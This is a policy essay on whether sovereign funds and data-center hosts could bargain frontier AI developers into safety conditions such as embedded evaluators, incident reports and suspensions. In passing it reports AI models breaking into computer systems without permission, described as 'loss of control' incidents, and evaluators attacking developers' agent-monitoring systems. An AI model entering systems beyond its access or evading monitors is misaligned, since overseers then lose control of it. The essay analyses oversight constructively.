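Gulf money could make AI development more dangerous even if the investors want it to be safe, because developers use it to buy chips and hire researchers, which speeds up their work. Washington encouraged the investment partly to speed up this work. In June 2023, the Biden White House arranged meetings between Sheikh Tahnoon and executives from Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, and Gulf funding for American AI companies rose fivefold in 2024, according to Phenomenal World.

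Money from large state funds was especially useful then, because frontier developers needed more than many venture capital firms could provide. Facebook raised $2.4 billion before it went public. By September 2026, Anthropic had raised more than $130 billion and OpenAI more than $180 billion, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. In October 2024, MGX was a main backer of OpenAI's $6.6 billion funding round.

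Gulf money probably had only a small effect by 2026. Suppose it gave every developer 5% more computing than they would otherwise have had. This is a high estimate, because other investors would have replaced much of the money. In Gan's model, quadrupling the computing used for research only doubles its pace, so 5% more computing makes research about 2.5% faster and shortens the 18-month dangerous period by about eight days.

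Gulf money would matter much more if it kept another developer in the race. In the same model, two developers take about 28 months to get through the dangerous period, with a 53% chance of catastrophe, while three take 18 months, with a 75% chance. An extra rival gives each developer more to gain from speeding up. These figures depend heavily on how the model treats the commercial prize, but they explain why a few billion dollars could matter more at a struggling developer than at a rich one.

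There is no good evidence that Gulf money has had this effect. xAI could probably have sold Humain's shares to someone else at a lower price. Without its UAE investors, OpenAI might have had to build fewer data centers, but it would almost certainly have kept competing to develop frontier AI.

Extra money could also make a developer more careful. A company that is running out of cash may release a model early to bring in revenue, or cut research that doesn't earn any. Whether it spends new money on caution depends partly on what its investors expect. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) raised the possibility that investments by Microsoft and Google were diluting safety as a priority at OpenAI and Anthropic. Investments by Gulf investors, who mostly talk about revenue in public, could have the same effect.

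## Could a safety condition on money or power work?

A Gulf fund or host could probably get a developer to accept conditions that are easy to meet, such as outside evaluators or prompt incident reports. It probably couldn't get the developer to delay an important model for long, unless the developer had nowhere else to get the money or power. Anthropic and OpenAI have already promised to meet some of the easier conditions. They can still change or reinterpret those promises, so a contract could help by penalizing breaches.

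### The bargaining rule

A developer accepts a safety condition only if meeting it costs less than losing the deal. The two sides could settle on any condition within that limit.

The mathematician John Nash proposed a way to predict where, in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). In his solution, the two sides choose the terms that make this product as large as possible:

(D − d) × (F − f)

D and F are what the deal is worth to the developer and the fund on those terms, and d and f are their outside options. Each bracket is one side's gain from making a deal. If the two sides have 10 units of gain to share, an even split gives 5 × 5 = 25 and a 9-to-1 split gives 9 × 1 = 9, so the formula predicts the even split.

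Nash assumed that each side knows the other's alternatives, but real negotiators bluff about theirs. The formula also leaves out how outsiders such as the US government might respond. It's still useful for seeing how a better outside option changes the result.

### A fund with $5 billion

Suppose a Gulf fund offers a developer $5 billion, and raising the same sum elsewhere would cost 10% ($0.5 billion) more. The developer will then accept a condition that costs it up to $0.5 billion. Anthropic took in over $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, or about $3.7 billion a month. The fund could therefore buy a concession worth at most about four days of revenue from a company of that size.

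The fund probably wouldn't get all of it. Suppose it values a safety condition at exactly what the condition costs the developer, and could invest its money equally well elsewhere. If c is the condition's cost in billions, the product of the two sides' gains is (0.5 − c) × c, which is largest when c is 0.25. If the fund instead expects to earn $0.3 billion more on these shares than on its next-best investment, the product becomes (0.5 − c) × (0.3 + c), which is largest when c is 0.1. The fund gets less safety because it has more to lose by walking away. If it expected to earn an extra $0.5 billion or more, it would get no condition at all. MGX, which bought more Anthropic shares in November, looks like this kind of investor.

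At its ceiling of half a billion dollars, the fund would still pay for a lot of testing. METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and reviews developers' safety claims, raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, about a seventh of that amount.

The fund would pay for much less delay. If a new model would raise Anthropic's revenue by 10%, each month of delay would cost about $370 million, and the fund's maximum of $0.5 billion would cover six weeks. Falling behind a competitor could cost far more, since a 1% drop in a valuation of $1.5 trillion is $15 billion, thirty times that maximum. According to thezvi, Anthropic claims in its prospectus that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't use AI to build better AI, so its directors would probably regard a long delay as very expensive.

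The fund could demand more if nobody else would supply the money, because the developer would then lose whatever it could have earned with the $5 billion. If the developer would have spent the money on computing that brought in $12 billion, it would lose $7 billion, and the fund could demand up to eight weeks of revenue instead of four days. OpenAI's difficult autumn round fell between these two cases, since OpenAI could probably have replaced the UAE's money, but only at a noticeably lower valuation.

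### A host with 200 megawatts

The most a host can get a developer to concede depends mostly on how much spare computing capacity the developer has. Spare capacity is capacity doing work that barely covers its cost, such as low-priority experiments, so the developer can reassign it at little loss. In an example with invented numbers, a host threatens to withdraw 200 megawatts, which the developer would need at least a year to replace. Each megawatt of important work earns the developer $15 million a year more than it costs, and moving the work costs $100 million.

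| The developer's position | Loss if replacement takes one year | Loss if it takes two years |
|---|---|---|
| No spare capacity | $3.1 billion | $6.1 billion |
| 100 MW spare | $1.6 billion | $3.1 billion |
| 200 MW spare | $0.1 billion | $0.1 billion |
| No spare, but can rent elsewhere for an extra $5 million per MW a year | $1.1 billion | $2.1 billion |

The same threat could therefore be worth $3.1 billion or almost nothing. The host would struggle to tell which, because the developer knows how much of its computing it could reassign and has a strong incentive to exaggerate that amount.

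A year-long shutdown of Stargate UAE would also cost G42 about $1.5 billion in idle equipment, so OpenAI might reasonably doubt that Abu Dhabi would order one over a missed safety report.

A rent discount would be more credible than a threat to cut power, because the host wouldn't have to switch anything off. If the developer paid $10 million a year per megawatt for 200 megawatts, the lease could reduce the rent by 5% for as long as the developer met the condition. That would save the developer $100 million a year, probably more than it costs to let in a team of evaluators. But the host would have to want safer AI enough to give up that much rent.

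### Four draft conditions

A lawyer would need many pages for each of these, but the main terms could be short:

1. Evaluators: the developer gives an independent group ongoing access to its models, training records and staff. The group can publish its findings without the developer's approval.
2. Incident reports: the developer tells a named regulator within 72 hours of learning that one of its models has entered a computer system without permission, or that someone has stolen its model weights.
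3. Safety framework: the developer follows the safety framework it had published when it signed, unless the evaluators agree that a change doesn't weaken it.
4. Suspension: after a serious incident, the host can refuse to switch on new capacity for up to 60 days, or until the evaluators confirm that the developer has dealt with the cause.

| Condition | Cost to the developer | How an outsider could check it | Penalty for breaking it |
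|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Low: staff time and some risk of leaks | The evaluators can say what they couldn't see | The fund holds back its next installment |
| Incident reports | Low, apart from bad publicity | Victims, employees or evaluators may reveal an unreported incident | A fixed payment for each late report |
| Safety framework | Anything from very low to very high, depending on the rule | Evaluators can check rules that are precise | The fund holds back its next installment |
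| Suspension | About $0.5 billion for 60 days at 200 MW | Electricity meters | The new capacity stays off |

A fund could hold back an installment only if it invested in stages, and developers that can get all their money upfront won't like that.

Sending the technical findings to independent evaluators, rather than to the fund, would also reduce the risk of a CFIUS review. The fund would need to know only whether the developer had met the condition.

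### What Anthropic and OpenAI have accepted

Both companies have already promised something close to the first condition. In September, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They would check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine its training methods as well as its finished models. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI would adopt the same approach, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. The article doesn't mention a similar promise for xAI.

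Outside testing was not new. A year earlier, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) had described independent assessments as a way to check safety claims and find blind spots. The September promise went further because an evaluator who works inside a company can see how it makes decisions as well as how a finished model performs.

Anthropic has kept much of the promise with METR. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, though it can require narrow redactions, which METR can question in public. Anthropic's other evaluators get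 less access, and those in the lowest tier need its approval to publish.

The first evaluator Anthropic named, the consulting firm Accenture, would be a poor choice for a safety condition. Accenture and Anthropic run a joint business group, and Anthropic is paying for the evaluation, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Other evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a developer while doing other significant business with it. A Gulf fund could require evaluators to meet that standard, or offer to pay them itself, but people who distrust Abu Dhabi might not trust evaluators it pays. The evaluator METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its work, although developers give it free use of their models.

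OpenAI has kept less of its promise. In November it signed agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they may see material including source code, training data and saved copies of unfinished models. But thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* points out that these are short pilots on narrow subjects. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks. The evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and none is checking whether the company follows its own safety commitments.

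Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired called the arrangement a retreat from Altman's promise. They have a grievance, but the published terms support them, because a four-month project isn't "ongoing" access. OpenAI describes these agreements as a first phase, and Transluce and OpenAI plan a longer assessment with broader access in early 2027.

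METR's report of 5 November is an example of what deep access can reveal. After about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviews with its staff, METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. It concluded that Anthropic's public risk report had understated the acceleration.

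Anthropic redacted much of the evidence. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining the speedup in detail would help others go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes him as saying that the project began well before the September promise and is separate from it. We therefore can't judge from the report whether Anthropic's embedded evaluators are working well.

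A Gulf fund would get little by asking for "evaluators" in general, because Anthropic and OpenAI could both say they already have them. It could instead ask for specific terms. According to CNA, METR proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish promptly, and disclose any redactions or limits on access. Anthropic already accepts some of these terms. OpenAI would have to change more, and it was the one that still needed UAE money in December.

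### Incidents, broken rules and suspensions

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, already requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, generally within 15 days. But it defines these incidents mainly as events that cause death or injury, so a model that broke into a company's computers without hurting anyone might not count. The second draft condition would cover such a break-in and shorten the deadline.

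A developer can report only the incidents it notices. METR staff spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and later did the same at OpenAI with the research group Redwood Research. They found new weaknesses both times. A contract would also need a definition of an incident that leaves little room for argument. California sued OpenAI in November, and its attorney general described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", ITPro reported. OpenAI may well contest that count.

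The third condition is harder to define. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that developers' safety frameworks have "weak teeth" and sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. An arbitrator couldn't easily enforce a rule that has no threshold.

Even when a rule sets a threshold, people can disagree about whether a developer has crossed it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, from her reading of METR's report and Anthropic's policy, Anthropic had already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic promised its own report on where it stands. If $5 billion depended on the answer, Anthropic would have a strong reason to interpret the threshold in its own favor and to share less with METR next time.

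A narrower rule might work better. A contract could delay the fund's next installment until the developer had publicly answered an evaluator's objections. An outsider could easily check whether the developer had answered, and nobody would have to prove that a model was dangerous. For example, METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report and didn't think the report adequately supported its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey with badly framed questions. Anthropic loses no money when an evaluator publishes a finding like this, but under such a contract its next installment could be delayed until it responded.

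Some critics think developers' own standards are too low to be worth enforcing. Anthropic hopes its good practices will spread to other companies in what it calls a "race to the top", but thezvi considers that top "still woefully inadequate" in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. A fund without its own experts would struggle to write stricter standards that a developer would accept.

Suspension is the easiest condition to enforce, since the host only has to leave the power off. On the assumptions in the 200-megawatt example, a 60-day wait would cost the developer about $0.5 billion in lost profit. The developer might also owe rent on capacity it couldn't use. Anthropic plans to spend $252 billion on contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft "regardless of actual usage", according to the Wall Street Journal, which thezvi quotes. A developer would ask not to pay rent during any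 suspension, and the host would then share the cost.

This condition could also undermine incident reporting. A developer that expects to lose $0.5 billion if it reports a break-in will be tempted to hide it. To reduce that temptation, the contract could allow the full 60 days only if the developer hid the incident or reported it late, and require only a short review after a prompt report. Neither version would stop the developer from training its next model in the United States.

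### Norway's exclusions

Norway's oil fund, the Government Pension Fund Global, owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares. Since 2004 it has had an independent Council on Ethics, which recommends excluding companies that cause severe harm, such as environmental damage or human rights abuses. Norges Bank, which manages the fund, decides whether to exclude them and publishes its decision. The embarrassment caused by the council's published reasons can hurt a company more than the sale of its shares.

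In 2008 the fund excluded the mining company Rio Tinto because of its interest in the Grasberg mine in Indonesia, which discharges huge amounts of waste into a river. The fund readmitted Rio Tinto in 2019, after the company sold its interest to an Indonesian state company for its own commercial reasons. The mine kept operating, and the exclusion did not make the river any cleaner.

Economists have found that selling a company's shares usually does little to change its behavior, because other investors buy them at nearly the same price. In Heinkel, Kraus and Zechner's model in *The Effect of Green Investment on Corporate Behavior* (2001), polluting companies reform only if investors with about a fifth or more of all invested money refuse to hold their shares. Berk and van Binsbergen (2021), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, estimated that divestment raises companies' cost of capital too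 little to affect their investment decisions.

Talking to companies seems to work better. *Active Ownership* (Dimson, Karakaş and Li, 2015) studied a large asset manager's private talks with American companies about environmental, social and governance problems, and found that about 18% of the attempts succeeded. The manager may have chosen companies that were likely to agree, and many of its requests were for changes such as better disclosure, which are closer to the less demanding safety conditions than to a pause.

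The council's method would transfer well to AI, because an independent body that examines a developer and publishes its reasons would be more believable than a private judgment by MGX. But the threat to sell would not work well, because Anthropic has plenty of other buyers for its shares. Norway has also hesitated to exclude large technology companies. In November 2025 its parliament suspended new ethical exclusions while it reviewed the rules, after the government warned that the fund might otherwise have to sell its shares in some of the world's most valuable technology companies.

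### Lending standards

The International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank that lends to private companies, requires borrowers to meet standards in areas such as pollution, working conditions and resettlement. It checks a project before lending, writes the standards into the loan agreement and pays in stages. In 2003 ten commercial banks adopted a version of these rules called the Equator Principles, and more than a hundred institutions have since joined, including First Abu Dhabi Bank. For the riskiest projects, the principles also require an independent consultant to check compliance.

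The standards haven't always protected people near the projects. In 2008 IFC lent $450 million towards a coal power plant at Mundra in India, which cost about $4 billion. Local fishing communities complained of damage to their water and livelihoods. In 2013, when the plant was already running, IFC's own complaints office found serious failings in how IFC had reviewed and supervised the project. IFC's management disputed many of the findings and didn't cancel the loan.

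The Dakota Access oil pipeline in the United States was a similar test for the Equator Principles. Seventeen banks, most of them members, agreed to lend $2.5 billion for it in 2016. The Standing Rock Sioux Tribe objected that the pipeline endangered its water and sacred sites. ING, BNP Paribas and the Norwegian bank DNB sold their shares of the loan in 2017, but the project kept its funding, and oil began flowing that June.

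There is little good evidence of the Equator Principles' overall effect. *Banking on the Equator* (Scholtens and Dam, 2007) found that member banks had stronger social and environmental policies than other banks, but that may only be because responsible banks were more likely to join. It's also hard to know which harmful projects never went ahead because their backers expected banks to refuse.

Stargate UAE resembles the projects these lenders would finance. It's a single site with a long construction schedule, and its owners may need to borrow for each phase. Lenders could release money for the next phase only after an independent expert had confirmed that the last one met agreed standards. This would work well for protecting model weights and reporting incidents at the site, but less well for OpenAI's decisions about testing and release, because OpenAI makes those in San Francisco and G42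 may be the borrower. IFC also had years of experience with dams and mines when it wrote its standards, while evaluators still disagree about how to establish that a frontier model is safe.

### A joint demand from several funds

Funds could demand more by acting together. Suppose three funds each offer a developer $5 billion, and the developer would pay an extra 10% to replace $5 billion, 20% to replace $10 billion and 30% to replace all $15 billion. One fund alone could then demand a condition that costs the developer up to $0.5 billion. Two together could demand up to $2 billion, and all three up to $4.5 billion, nine times as much as one fund alone.

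The developer would try to divide the three funds. If they demand a condition that would cost the developer $3 billion, it can privately offer one fund a $0.5 billion discount on the shares that fund buys. If that fund accepts, the other two can cost the developer at most $2 billion by leaving. The developer would then lose at most $2.5 billion, which is less than the cost of the condition. It would lose only the $0.5 billion if the other two invested anyway, which they might do to avoid missing out on the shares.

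A cheaper condition creates a different temptation, which is to leave enforcement to the others. If the condition costs only $1.5 billion, any two of the funds can enforce it, so the third can take a discount and still benefit from safer AI. But if two funds take the discount, the demand fails.

Gulf, Norwegian and Singaporean funds would make an odd coalition. Singapore's GIC and Abu Dhabi's MGX both led Anthropic's February 2026 round, so they could have made a joint request then. Norway's fund buys almost only listed shares, so it could own shares in Anthropic or SpaceX but couldn't join a private OpenAI round. Even if all the funds voted their listed shares together, they would have too few votes to overrule Anthropic's founders or, at SpaceX, Musk. But Norway has no AI data-center deal with OpenAI to protect, and its support would make it harder to dismiss a Gulf safety demand as a cover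 for surveillance.

Climate alliances show how quickly financial institutions can abandon a joint commitment. The six largest American banks left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance around the start of 2025, under pressure from Republican politicians, and the alliance closed that October. Texas and ten other states had sued the asset managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, claiming they had illegally worked together to reduce coal production. Funds that jointly demanded slower AI development could face a similar lawsuit. A joint demand for evaluators would be easier to defend, because it wouldn't directly restrict what the developer sells.

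The funds could reduce the temptation to defect by signing a contract that takes effect only when enough of them have joined. Each fund would then know it wasn't giving up shares for a demand bound to fail. They could also appoint one fund to negotiate. Dimson, Karakaş and Li (2021), in *Coordinated Engagements*, found that groups of investors succeeded more often when one led the discussions and others supported it.

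A few published proposals contain parts of this plan. Norges Bank's investment arm told companies in 2023 that it expects their boards to take responsibility for AI, manage its risks and explain how they use it, but it didn't threaten to withhold money from companies that didn't comply. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* (Amadori, Alfour and colleagues, 2025) proposes that countries outside the AI race form a coalition and put pressure on countries that try to build AI far more capable than people. That plan depends on governments acting together and goes much further than a term in an investment contract.

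Developers have also published terms that outsiders could use. In November, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that American law require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and limit how fast AI can improve itself. He wrote that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily and hoped to formalize them over time. A group of funds could offer Anthropic money in return for making those steps binding now, and offer OpenAI the same terms before it goes public.
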